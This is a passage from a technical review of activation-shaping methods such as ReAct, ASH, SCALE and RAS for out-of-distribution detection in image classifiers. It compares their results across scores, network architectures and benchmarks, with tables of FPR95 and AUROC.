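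On the four-dataset suite, the two parts again have different strengths. The decisive part had an FPR95 of 6.71% on iNaturalist and 43.48% on Textures, while the insignificant part had 42.80% on iNaturalist and 8.53% on Textures. ActSub averaged 15.14%, compared with 20.05% for SCALE. On MobileNetV2, ActSub averaged 21.70% and SCALE 34.18%, but most of that gain came from the decisive part, which averaged 23.68% alone. The insignificant part was a poor detector on this network, averaging 68.85%. This may be because MobileNetV2 has only 1,280 penultimate units for the same 1,000 classes, which leaves far fewer directions that have no effect on the logits.

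## Which scores gain from shaped activations?

Nearly all the results so far come from using shaped activations with the energy score. Other scores can use the same activations, but their gains vary widely because they depend on different properties of the logits or activations.

### Shifts and scaling

Shifting all logits by the same amount changes the energy score but not MSP. In the constructed five-unit network, clipping activations at 2 lowers both of the unfamiliar input's logits by 3, so its energy score also falls by 3 while its MSP stays at 0.73.

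Equal shifts of all logits are probably small in a ResNet-50, since Zöngür and colleagues found that the direction that produces them has very little influence on the logits. Clipping may more often lower a group of leading logits, such as those of several dog breeds. Energy then falls, but MSP changes little because the gaps between the competing classes stay the same.

Multiplying an input's activations by s has the same effect on the softmax as changing the temperature, apart from the biases. The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax, so scaling by s corresponds to T = 1/s. Calibration methods commonly use one temperature for all inputs, whereas ASH-S and SCALE in effect use a different one for each input. On rectified activations, their s is at least 2.72, so T is at most 0.37.

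Scaling changes the softmax probabilities, although Djurisic and colleagues remark in a footnote that it doesn't. A low temperature can make MSP a worse detector. As T falls, MSP depends more on the gap between the two largest logits, which can be small for a dog of a familiar breed because another breed looks similar. The supplement to *GEN* (2023) reports a test on Swin, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Multiplying all its logits by five raised MSP's average FPR95 from 43.36% to 78.75%, while halving them lowered it to 37.33%.

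Rounding can make this worse. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads by about 17. An ASH-S factor of 20 raises a lead of 1 to about 20, so many inputs would tie with a score of 1.

Xu and colleagues found that SCALE had a higher AUROC than ordinary temperature scaling on OpenOOD v1.5, on both the near-OOD sets (81.36% against 77.14%) and the far-OOD sets (96.53% against 87.56%). They attribute the gain to SCALE's separate scaling factor for each input, but their SCALE detector uses energy and their temperature scaling detector uses MSP, so the comparison changes both the scaling and the score.

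### ReAct and ASH with three scores

ODIN perturbs each image slightly and divides the logits by a high temperature before computing MSP. According to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), at a high enough temperature this score depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit is above the others. Like MSP, ODIN is unaffected by adding the same constant to all logits. But at a high temperature it changes almost in proportion when the logits are scaled, whereas MSP levels off near 1.

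Sun and colleagues tested ReAct with all three scores, and Djurisic and colleagues did the same for ASH. The table gives average FPR95 for a ResNet-50 on the four-dataset ImageNet suite. The starting values differ because Djurisic and colleagues ran their own versions of the scores.

| Score | Without ReAct | With ReAct | Without ASH | With ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.95% | 58.28% | 64.76% | 37.86% |
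| ODIN | 56.48% | 44.10% | 50.80% | 28.59% |
| Energy | 58.41% | 31.43% | 57.47% | 22.80% |

ReAct lowers FPR95 by 27 points for energy, 12 for ODIN and 9 for MSP. The AUROC gains are much closer, at 6.8, 5.3 and 5.1 points respectively. Energy's extra benefit is therefore largest near the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

On CIFAR-10, ReAct lowered FPR95 by only two to three points with any of the scores. With ReAct applied, ODIN had a lower FPR95 there (28.81%) than energy (32.91%), although Sun and colleagues conclude that ReAct works best with energy. On CIFAR-100, ReAct helped energy most, lowering its FPR95 by 12 points, compared with six for ODIN and five for MSP.

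The ASH results don't compare the scores on equal terms, because Djurisic and colleagues used ASH-B with p = 65 for MSP and ASH-S with p = 90 for the other two. They don't explain the choice, but the effects of low temperatures and rounding would be good reasons to avoid ASH-S with MSP. With ASH-B at p = 65, energy's FPR95 fell by 35 points to 22.73%, while MSP's fell by 27 points. AUROC rose by about eight points for both.

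On the smaller datasets, MSP gained much less from ASH than Energy and ODIN did. On CIFAR-10, MSP's FPR95 was 48.69% without ASH and 48.86% with pruning alone at p = 95. On CIFAR-100, ASH-B lowered it from 80.06% to 76.04%. ASH-S lowered the FPR95 of Energy and ODIN by 10 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 26 to 27 points on CIFAR-100.

### ReAct and ASH together

ReAct and ASH each improve the energy score, but using both is no better than using ASH alone. Djurisic and colleagues combined a ReAct ceiling of 1.0 with ASH-S at p = 90 and got an FPR95 of 24.88% on ImageNet, compared with 22.80% for ASH-S alone. The combination was also slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (16.35% against 15.05%) and CIFAR-100 (41.64% against 41.40%).

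One possible reason is that clipping removes information that the scaling factor uses. Suppose an input has activations 8, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and ASH-S keeps the two strongest. They hold 10 of the total 13, so the factor is exp(13/10), or about 3.7. If ReAct first clips the 8 to 2, the two strongest hold 4 of 7, and the factor rises to exp(7/4), or about 5.8. Clipping makes the activations look less concentrated, so scaling penalizes the input less. DICE doesn't use such a factor, and combining it with ReAct did improve on ReAct's average.

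The test also used settings that suit each method separately. A higher ceiling might preserve more of the differences that ASH-S relies on.

### When clipping harms only energy

GEN is a score that uses only the softmax probabilities, so it too ignores shifts common to all logits. As Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, define it, the score is

−Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ

where the sum covers the M most probable classes. With their usual settings, γ = 0.1 and M = 100, even a small doubt about the predicted class lowers the score noticeably.

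They tested energy and GEN with ReAct on six ImageNet networks. The table shows average AUROC over four OOD sets for two of the networks, RepVGG and a refined ResNet-50 called ResNet-50-D, and for all six:

| Network | Energy | Energy with ReAct | GEN | GEN with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 71.25% | 77.68% | 82.75% | 84.58% |
| RepVGG | 76.29% | 65.42% | 81.33% | 86.32% |
| Average of six | 80.08% | 80.05% | 85.74% | 87.25% |

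On RepVGG, clipping lowers the energy score's AUROC by 11 points but raises GEN's by five. If both detectors used the same ceiling, they scored the same clipped logits, so clipping must have made the probabilities more informative and the overall size of the logits less informative. A drop in energy's AUROC therefore doesn't show that clipping has destroyed the useful information in the activations.

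### Scores that use activations directly

Some scores measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data:

- The nearest-neighbour score, from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescales every list of activations to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example.
- The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little.
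- ViM, from *ViM* (2022), starts with the energy score and subtracts a penalty for the part of the activations that lies outside the main directions found in the training data.

Shaping can affect such scores very differently from energy. In the five-unit network, let the familiar input be the only training example and apply the same treatment to both inputs. A detector based on distance works better when the unfamiliar input is far from the familiar one:

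| Treatment | Familiar energy minus unfamiliar energy | Distance after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.76 | 1.39 |
| clipping at 2 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| RAS | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| SCALE | 6.5 | 1.39 |
| keeping the two strongest units | −1.3 | 1.41 |

The activation of 8 pushes the energy score toward the wrong answer but helps a distance score, so clipping it removes evidence that the distance score could use. SCALE has no effect on the distance because the rescaling cancels SCALE's factor. The example can't show whether real detectors improve, since that also depends on how far familiar inputs are from one another.

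Djurisic and colleagues combined ASH with the nearest-neighbour score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They applied ASH after the network's fourth stage, before it produced the final activations. The average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 28.49% without ASH:

| Version | Pruning percentage p | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 65 | 28.10% |
| ASH-S | 80 | 26.90% |
| ASH-S | 90 | 28.18% |
| ASH-B | 40 | 21.53% |
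| ASH-B | 65 | 35.12% |
| ASH-B | 90 | 37.54% |

ASH-S makes little difference, which is expected if the later rescaling cancels its factor and leaves only the effect of pruning. ASH-B improves detection greatly at p = 40 but makes it considerably worse at the other two settings. Even at p = 40 the gain is uneven, with FPR95 falling from 27.97% to 11.21% on SVHN but rising from 24.68% to 27.29% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs. It is unclear how wide the useful range of p is, because only three settings were tested.

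Sun and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis score as less compatible with ReAct because it doesn't use the network's output. But Guglielmo and Masana found that RAS can help it. They also tested a simpler change that gives every input's activations the same length, which RAS does too. These are average FPR95s:

| Training data | Network | Mahalanobis | With equal lengths | With RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
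| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 79.5% | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 48.9% |

Equal lengths account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10 but little of it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, RAS barely changes the original score's result, but it lowers FPR95 from 62.5% to 49.8% for a variant that also includes the distance from the training data as a whole.

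With energy, RAS raised average AUROC on all four of OpenOOD's main set-ups. It does the same with GEN, but not with ViM:

| Training data | GEN | GEN with RAS | ViM | ViM with RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.30% | 90.61% | 90.61% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.23% | 82.47% | 75.26% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.29% | 89.03% | 82.86% | 83.47% |
| ImageNet | 84.60% | 85.89% | 84.29% | 82.47% |

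In Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet results, RAS makes ViM worse, lowering AUROC by 1.8 points and raising FPR95 from 43.04% to 45.13%. This contradicts their claim that RAS "guarantees a consistent performance improvement" whichever score it is used with. RAS may be removing unusually strong activations that ViM would have penalised. However, the result may not apply to ViM as normally used, because they lacked some of the training data and set up ViM with evaluation data instead.

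### Does energy gain because it depends on total activation?

Total activation can affect energy by shifting the leading logits together or by stretching all the logits. ODIN helps separate these effects because it changes with stretching but not with a common shift. With ASH-S, ODIN gains almost as much as energy on both CIFAR datasets and about two thirds as much on ImageNet. Stretching therefore probably provides most of ASH-S's benefit.

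On ImageNet, ReAct lowers the error rate by 27 points with the energy score and by nine with MSP. This suggests that much of energy's gain comes from changes in logit size that have little effect on MSP. The 18-point difference doesn't measure that part of the gain, because the two scores start from different error rates and because MSP also depends partly on total activation, since stretching the logits widens the gaps between them.

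RAS is a more direct test because it gives every input the same total activation. On the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet, Guglielmo and Masana measured an average FPR95 of 50.46% for energy alone, 42.46% with ReAct and 40.92% with RAS. Energy can therefore improve as much as it does with ReAct without using differences in total activation. Those differences may be partly noise that both methods reduce. SCALE, which adds information about how evenly the activation is spread, lowered FPR95 further, to 34.02%.

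If ReAct mainly corrects a weakness of energy, a score without that weakness should gain less from it. Xu and colleagues' OpenOOD results support this for near-OOD inputs, where ReAct with energy had an FPR95 of 66.75%, slightly worse than GEN (65.30%) and MSP with temperature scaling (64.51%), neither of which used shaped activations. But on far-OOD inputs, ReAct with energy was clearly better, at 26.31% against 35.62% for GEN and 46.67% for MSP with temperature scaling.

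## Which network architectures do these methods suit?

Much of the evidence for activation shaping comes from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its penultimate activations are rectified, so none are negative. Many newer image classifiers don't rectify these activations, and on some of them ASH gives most unfamiliar images higher scores than familiar ones.

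### Convolutional networks with rectified activations

ReAct also improves detection on other rectified networks, though by varying amounts. Sun and colleagues tested it on MobileNet-v2, a small network suited to phones, and on two ImageNet networks without batch normalisation. One uses weight normalisation and the other uses group normalisation, which calculates new statistics from each image. These are averages on the four-dataset suite:

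| Network | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 62.39% | 45.02% | 84.91% | 89.47% |
| Weight normalisation | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |
| Group normalisation | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |

Clipping helps both networks without batch normalisation, but it helps the one with weight normalisation more than the one with group normalisation. On Textures, ReAct lowered FPR95 from 61.65% to 13.74% with weight normalisation, but only from 69.17% to 62.50% with group normalisation, where AUROC worsened from 83.22% to 81.76%.

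ASH needs different settings on different rectified networks. Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-S worked well on a DenseNet-121 at its usual p = 90, with an average FPR95 of 30.30%. VGG-16 needed heavier pruning. Raising p to 99 lowered its FPR95 by more than ten points, to 41.49%, though ASH-B still did better on that network. On a ResNet-50, the same increase in p nearly doubled the error rate.

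Regmi compared the methods on five rectified networks, using extended versions of the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC:

| Network | Near: energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE | Far: energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.52% | 68.81% | 71.33% | 74.20% | 88.09% | 92.98% | 94.43% | 95.39% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.54% | 75.00% | 76.61% | 78.60% | 88.23% | 93.10% | 94.06% | 95.05% |
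| ResNeXt-50 | 71.61% | 74.13% | 75.25% | 76.20% | 87.86% | 92.69% | 93.47% | 93.54% |
| DenseNet-201 | 68.68% | 73.65% | 52.30% | 73.72% | 87.15% | 92.65% | 92.17% | 92.70% |
| RegNet-Y-16 | 84.76% | 75.37% | 67.81% | 82.90% | 93.82% | 86.17% | 83.94% | 94.16% |

On the first three networks, which have closely related designs, every method improves on energy and SCALE does best. On RegNet-Y-16, ReAct and ASH do much worse than energy, and SCALE makes little difference. Rectified activations therefore do not guarantee a gain. AdaSCALE, another shaping method, still improved detection on this network, to 89.18% on the near-OOD sets and 95.84% on the far-OOD sets.

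Oddly, ASH on DenseNet-201 performs close to chance on near-OOD inputs but scores five points higher than energy on far-OOD inputs. The pruning percentage may be a poor choice for the near-OOD sets.

### How negative activations break the scaling factor

Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet networks and find that only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have penultimate activations that can't be negative. The others include vision transformers, EfficientNets and several versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modernised design.

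In vision transformers and ConvNeXt, negative activations come from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an input's activations from each one, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier and constant to each unit. In EfficientNets, they come from SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. SiLU's output can't fall below about −0.28, so these negative activations are small, but there can be many of them.

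SCALE and ASH-S both use the ratio r = Q/Q_p, the total activation divided by the part held by the strongest units. With rectified activations, r is at least 1. With negative activations, positive and negative values cancel in Q, so r can have any value. Suppose an input has only three activations, and Q_p covers the highest one:

| Activations | Q | Q_p | r | Scaling factor exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
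| 4, 3, 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 |
| 4, −3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 4, −3, −3 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.61 |

The first two inputs have activations of the same magnitudes, but the first gets a factor more than four times as large because one activation differs in sign. For the third input, Q is negative and scaling shrinks the activations. If Q_p is close to zero, r can become a very large positive or negative number.

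The problem is especially clear with layer normalisation, because every input's activations add up to exactly zero before the learned multipliers and constants are applied. At that point r would be zero and SCALE would change nothing. The multipliers and constants make Q differ between inputs, but Q still doesn't measure how much activity there is. Kim and colleagues found that r no longer separates ID from OOD inputs on the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and that it can even be higher for OOD inputs.

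### When a detector does worse than guessing

Guglielmo and Masana compared the methods on three ImageNet networks with negative activations, after tuning all of them except energy and RAS on separate OOD data. The table gives average AUROC on the OpenOOD sets:

| Method | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.76% | 59.36% | 72.35% |
| ReAct | 84.27% | 80.85% | 79.12% |
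| DICE | 43.32% | 58.10% | 75.53% |
| ASH-P | 63.24% | 16.89% | 22.32% |
| ASH-S | 56.18% | 26.86% | 22.68% |
| SCALE | 59.05% | 65.22% | 68.64% |
| RAS | 83.78% | 84.86% | 81.48% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the score usually ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order. With ASH-S on ViT-B/16, a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one about 77% of the time. The score is still informative, since reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 77.32%. For ASH-P on ConvNeXt-B, the same change would raise it to 83.11%, close to the AUROC of RAS. But an operator would need OOD data to know the sign was wrong, and reversing it would make ASH fail on a ResNet-50.

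Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failure of ASH and SCALE to the ratio r. This can't be the main reason for ASH, because ASH-P prunes without using r and fails just as badly on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. SCALE uses r without pruning, yet it stays well above 50% on both networks and outperforms energy on ConvNeXt-B.

Pruning is a more likely cause. ASH removes the lowest activations first, which in these networks are the most negative ones. In a rectified network the lowest activations are close to zero, but a strongly negative activation can be important evidence for a class, because multiplying it by a negative weight raises the logit. Suppose a class has weights 1, −1 and 0. A familiar input with activations 2, −3 and 1 has a logit of 5, and an unfamiliar input with activations 4, 0 and −1 has a logit of 4. If pruning keeps only the highest activation, the logits become 2 and 4, so the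 unfamiliar input now has the higher logit.

Results for VRA, which also sets low activations to zero and doesn't use r, give some support to this explanation. Kim and colleagues measured AUROCs of 41.40% for VRA on ViT-B/16 and 38.95% on BEiTv2-B, another vision transformer. But VRA scored higher than energy on Swin-B (71.80% against 64.20%) and ConvNeXt-B (69.10% against 57.63%).

ASH-P also seems to have had limited tuning. At p = 0 it changes nothing and would match energy, so a search that included very light pruning should have avoided the worst results.

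DICE can handle negative activations in principle, because it ranks weights by their products with average activations, whatever the signs. But a unit can matter even when its average activation is near zero. If a unit's activation is 3 for half of the familiar images and −3 for the rest, its average is zero, so DICE may remove weights that matter for every image. This might explain some of DICE's poor results, but not why it does better than energy on ViT-B/16.

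### Why clipping and ranking keep working

ReAct changes only activations above its ceiling, so it keeps the evidence in negative activations and doesn't depend on a sum in which positive and negative values cancel. Oh and colleagues found the same contrast on Swin-T, a smaller vision transformer, where ReAct had an average AUROC of 83.69% and ASH had 45.26%.

Limiting activations only from above may not be enough for networks with negative activations. Kim and colleagues found that, in these networks, extreme values in both directions were more common for OOD inputs. LAPS, which limits activations from below as well as above, had a higher AUROC than ReAct on all seven such networks they tested, but on only one of their three rectified networks.

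RAS depends only on the order of the activations, so their signs don't affect the procedure. Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS beats every compared method except on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but in their results ReAct also has a slightly higher AUROC on EfficientNet-B0, and ASH-S and SCALE do better on ImageNet-200.

In a separate comparison, AdaSCALE had slightly higher AUROCs than RAS on all three networks, while RAS had lower FPR95s. AdaSCALE's success is surprising because its published formula uses the same signed ratio as SCALE.

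### Is the energy score part of the problem?

ReAct's gain of 21 points on ConvNeXt-B looks impressive partly because energy performs so poorly there. Kim and colleagues also tested plain MSP, which needs no shaping. The table gives average AUROC on the OpenOOD sets for their seven ImageNet networks with negative activations. The last three columns are repaired versions of SCALE:

| Network | MSP | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | r after ReLU | r from absolute values | With anti-coherence |
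|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.33% | 64.20% | 81.47% | 63.58% | 76.06% | 77.51% | 83.29% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.75% | 72.82% | 84.87% | 51.24% | 76.72% | 81.05% | 85.06% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62% | 72.05% | 78.71% | 68.31% | 78.73% | 81.59% | 82.92% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33% | 57.63% | 80.10% | 64.32% | 79.62% | 81.45% | 86.32% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01% | 77.71% | 74.73% | 80.49% | 80.19% | 80.49% | 83.44% |
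| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.47% | 66.60% | 77.71% | 50.79% | 67.30% | 80.89% | 82.52% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81% | 78.72% | 84.94% | 66.84% | 75.38% | 81.17% | 86.00% |

MSP beats energy on all seven networks, by as much as 23 points. ReAct does better than energy on six of them but better than MSP on only three. So much of ReAct's benefit on these networks may come from making up for a poor choice of score.

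Whether a method appears to help can also depend on the measure. On the far-OOD sets with EfficientNetV2-L, Regmi found that adding ReAct to energy improved FPR95 from 74.48% to 60.05% but worsened AUROC from 81.13% to 75.33%. MSP outperformed energy on both measures, with or without ReAct, reaching an FPR95 of 54.74% and an AUROC of 87.92%.

### Repairing the scaling factor

One repair, which Kim and colleagues took from an earlier method called LTS, sets negative activations to zero when computing r. Their own repair uses the absolute value of every activation instead. For the activations 4, −3 and 1, the first repair gives r = 5/4 = 1.25 and the second gives r = 8/4 = 2. With either repair, r is at least 1.

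Using absolute values works better than the ReLU repair on all seven networks, with the largest difference, nearly 14 points, on EfficientNet-B1. On DeiT3-B, where the original SCALE already beat energy, absolute values leave AUROC unchanged but lower FPR95 from 65.09% to 62.53%.

Even with absolute values, SCALE beats MSP on only three of the seven networks. With the anti-coherence correction, which lowers the factor when many contributions oppose the predicted class, it beats MSP on all seven. The correction raises AUROC by 1.3 to 5.8 points on these networks, more than on any of the rectified ImageNet networks, but it worsens FPR95 on ViT-B/16 from 61.10% to 63.18%.

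### Distance scores on newer networks

Detectors that compare an input's activations with those of the training data do better still on networks with negative activations. Kim and colleagues compared their full method with several of these, including the Mahalanobis score and CADRef. CADRef measures how far activations are from the average for the predicted class, treating those that support the class separately from those that oppose it. The table gives AUROC:

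| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 66.58% | 51.56% | 86.74% | 86.77% | 87.30% |
| CADRef | 89.43% | 86.60% | 87.24% | 86.24% | 88.07% |
| SCALE with both corrections | 90.65% | 87.27% | 83.29% | 82.92% | 86.32% |

The Mahalanobis score is little better than guessing on MobileNetV2 but beats the corrected SCALE on the three networks with negative activations. On each of the seven such networks, at least one method based on training data had a higher AUROC than the corrected SCALE. An operator may not have the training data statistics that these methods need.

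Shaping can also improve a distance score on these networks. Guglielmo and Masana found that RAS lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 33.6% to 22.1% on ConvNeXt-B and from 52.4% to 37.6% on a Swin transformer. Most of that reduction came from giving every input's activations the same length, which alone lowered FPR95 to 24.3% and 38.9%.

### Architecture or training?

Two networks with the same architecture can give very different results. For the Mahalanobis score on the OpenOOD sets, Kim and colleagues report an FPR95 of 53.67% on ConvNeXt-B and 83.64% on ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana, who used other trained versions of these networks, report 33.6% on ConvNeXt-B and 49.5% on ResNet-50. Implementation details may account for some of the difference, but the weights are a likely cause.

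Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined networks from torchvision, a widely used library. The networks in its later versions classify familiar images more accurately but detect OOD inputs considerably worse. Xiong and colleagues explain the decline by examining how training changes the largest logits of ID and OOD inputs.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet that differed only in their training method. They found that many detectors worked well after standard training but deteriorated with other training methods. Detectors that use richer information from inside the network deteriorated less.

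Training could therefore explain part of the energy score's poor results on ConvNeXt-B, or ReAct's failure on RegNet-Y-16. Training can't remove the flaw in SCALE's original ratio, because positive and negative activations cancel however the network was trained. Training a ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50 in the same way, then testing every method on both, would show the effect of architecture more clearly.

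All these comparisons concern image classifiers. Sun and colleagues left the use of ReAct on other tasks to later research.

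## What do these methods cost, and do their gains hold on other tests?

Changing a network's activations is cheap compared with retraining it, but most shaping methods need data before anyone can use them. Some need familiar images to set up the change itself, and nearly all have a setting to tune:

| Method | ID data for the change | Setting | How the original researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
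| ReAct | activations, to set the ceiling | percentile | noise images |
| DICE | average activations, to rank the weights | share of weights removed | noise images |
| ASH | none | pruning percentage | best result among the values tried |
| SCALE | none | percentile | OpenOOD's validation images |
| RAS | average activation at each rank | none | not needed |

Kim and colleagues point out that privacy constraints often make training data unavailable once a network is in use. DICE can need a lot of this data. Sun and Li averaged activations over ImageNet's entire training set of about 1.2 million images. ASH and SCALE do not need training data, but they still need some familiar images to set the detection threshold.

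### Tuning with unfamiliar examples

If developers tune a percentile on examples of unfamiliar inputs, the test results show how well the detector handles inputs like those examples. They are weaker evidence that it can handle other unfamiliar inputs, which may affect the activations differently.

Sun and colleagues tuned ReAct on random noise, which contains no information about the test photographs. They also checked that noise produces the same upward-skewed unit averages in a ResNet-50 as unfamiliar photographs do. This supports using noise for that network, but the check itself required unfamiliar photographs.

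OpenOOD v1.5 uses real photographs instead. Zhang and colleagues introduced its validation sets to replace the worse practice of tuning detectors on the test images. For ImageNet, the validation data are 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 unfamiliar ones from OpenImage-O. For the CIFAR datasets, they are 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Other images from OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet serve as test sets. The validation and test classes don't overlap, but the shared source may still favour tuned methods on these tests.

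The data used for tuning can change the chosen setting. ReAct's percentile for the ResNet-50 was 90 when tuned on noise, while Kim and colleagues arrived at 95 with OpenOOD's validation images. The 95th percentile sets a higher ceiling, and its FPR95 on the four-dataset suite was about four points worse.

### Classification accuracy

Shaping can also change which class the network predicts. Xu and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet as 76.18% unmodified, 75.58% with ReAct, 75.51% with ASH-S and 76.18% with SCALE. On OpenOOD's 45,000 familiar test images, the drop amounts to about 270 fewer correct answers for ReAct and 300 for ASH-S.

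The loss of accuracy depends on the setting. Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-S lowered accuracy from 76.13% to 76.01% when it pruned 65% of activations, to 74.98% at 90% and to 64.98% at 99%. ReAct lowered accuracy by 1.3 points at the ceiling Sun and colleagues preferred.

Sun and colleagues and Sun and Li both describe the remedy, which is to use the shaped activations or weights only for the score and classify accepted inputs with the originals. For a ResNet-50, computing the logits a second time adds about two million multiplications to the several billion it already performs. Zhang and colleagues list the same accuracy, 76.18%, for every post-hoc method on this network, as expected when the original activations and weights are used for classification.

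The remedy doesn't recover familiar inputs that the detector rejects. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects 2,250 of the 45,000, many more than the correct answers lost through shaping. The classifier would have misclassified some of those 2,250 anyway.

Xu and colleagues state that SCALE can't change the predicted class, because it multiplies all activations by the same factor. This is exactly true only if the biases are zero or SCALE multiplies them too. Its formula leaves them unscaled:

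z = s(Wa) + b

Here s is the scaling factor. Suppose the weighted sums for classes A and B are 2.0 and 1.9, and their biases are 0 and 0.3. The logits are 2.0 and 2.2, so the network predicts B. With s = 4, the logits become 8.0 and 7.9, so the prediction changes to A.

Such a change can happen only when the biases determine the order of the top classes. The identical accuracies of 76.18% suggest that this is rare on ImageNet, although they don't prove that every prediction stayed the same. LTS avoids the problem by scaling the logits after the biases are added. Kim and colleagues leave the biases unscaled in their detector, and found that omitting the biases did not affect performance.

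### Near-OOD and far-OOD error rates

The OpenOOD results for these methods use different versions of FPR95. Kim and colleagues count the OOD images accepted, while Xu and colleagues' OpenOOD figures appear to follow the benchmark's convention and count the ID images rejected.

The evidence is that, for plain energy on iNaturalist, Xu and colleagues list an FPR95 of 31.33% in their OpenOOD results and 55.72% in their four-dataset results, although the AUROCs are almost equal, at 90.63% and 89.95%. Guglielmo and Masana appear to use the benchmark's convention too, since their average for energy on ImageNet, 50.46%, equals the average of Xu and colleagues' five OpenOOD figures.

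The next table gives both error rates for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The shares of ID images rejected come from Xu and colleagues, and the shares of OOD images accepted are averages of Kim and colleagues' results for individual test sets:

| Method | Near-OOD, ID rejected | Near-OOD, OOD accepted | Far-OOD, ID rejected | Far-OOD, OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.56% | 80.69% | 38.40% | 54.38% |
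| ReAct | 66.75% | 75.45% | 26.31% | 34.24% |
| ASH-S | 62.03% | 72.20% | 16.86% | 18.86% |
| SCALE | 59.76% | 69.90% | 16.53% | 18.36% |

The methods rank in the same order on both measures. On the far-OOD sets, SCALE reduces energy's errors by 57% on one measure and 66% on the other. On the near-OOD sets, it reduces them by only about 13% on either measure. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, SCALE would still accept about 70% of the near-OOD images.

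Whether a method appears to help can depend on the measure used. On SSB-hard, the more difficult of the two near-OOD sets, ReAct raised the share of ID images rejected from 76.54% to 77.57% but lowered the share of OOD images accepted from 83.82% to 80.47%.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10

ASH-S greatly improved detection on CIFAR-10 in its original tests, but made it worse in later ones:

| Test | Network | OOD sets | Measure | Energy | ASH-S |
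|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djurisic and colleagues | DenseNet-101 | six | OOD accepted | 26.55% | 15.05% |
| Xu and colleagues | DenseNet-101 | four of those six | OOD accepted | 36.55% | 21.12% |
| Kim and colleagues | OpenOOD's ResNet-18 | OpenOOD's six | OOD accepted | 40.38% | 45.04% |
| Guglielmo and Masana | OpenOOD's ResNet-18 | OpenOOD's six | ID rejected | 48.24% | 77.47% |

Comparing 15.05% with 77.47% exaggerates the reversal, because the two figures measure different errors. Kim and colleagues' 45.04% measures the same error as the 15.05%, and on that measure ASH-S is about five points worse than energy. Both retests also found a lower AUROC with ASH-S than with energy, so the reversal is still real.

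The difference between the retests suggests that ASH-S gives a small group of unfamiliar images very high scores. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, the highest-scoring 5% of unfamiliar images outscored about 77% of familiar images with ASH-S, compared with 48% with plain energy. To catch 95% of unfamiliar images, a detector needs a threshold above most of that group, so it rejects many familiar images. The group hardly affects the other measure because it is a small share of the unfamiliar images.

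The choice of test sets also affects the results. Xu and colleagues used the same DenseNet-101 weights as the original tests but left out both sets of LSUN photographs, and the energy method's error rate rose by ten points. Zhang and colleagues exclude one of these sets, LSUN-Resize, from their benchmark because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

Different test sets can't explain the whole reversal, however. Three collections appear in both kinds of test, although OpenOOD removes some overlapping images from Places. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted, from Xu and colleagues for the DenseNet-101 and from Kim and colleagues for the ResNet-18:

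| Test set | DenseNet-101, energy | DenseNet-101, ASH-S | ResNet-18, energy | ResNet-18, ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 40.61% | 6.51% | 44.37% | 56.87% |
| Textures | 56.12% | 24.34% | 48.78% | 51.58% |
| Places | 39.40% | 48.45% | 44.03% | 44.10% |

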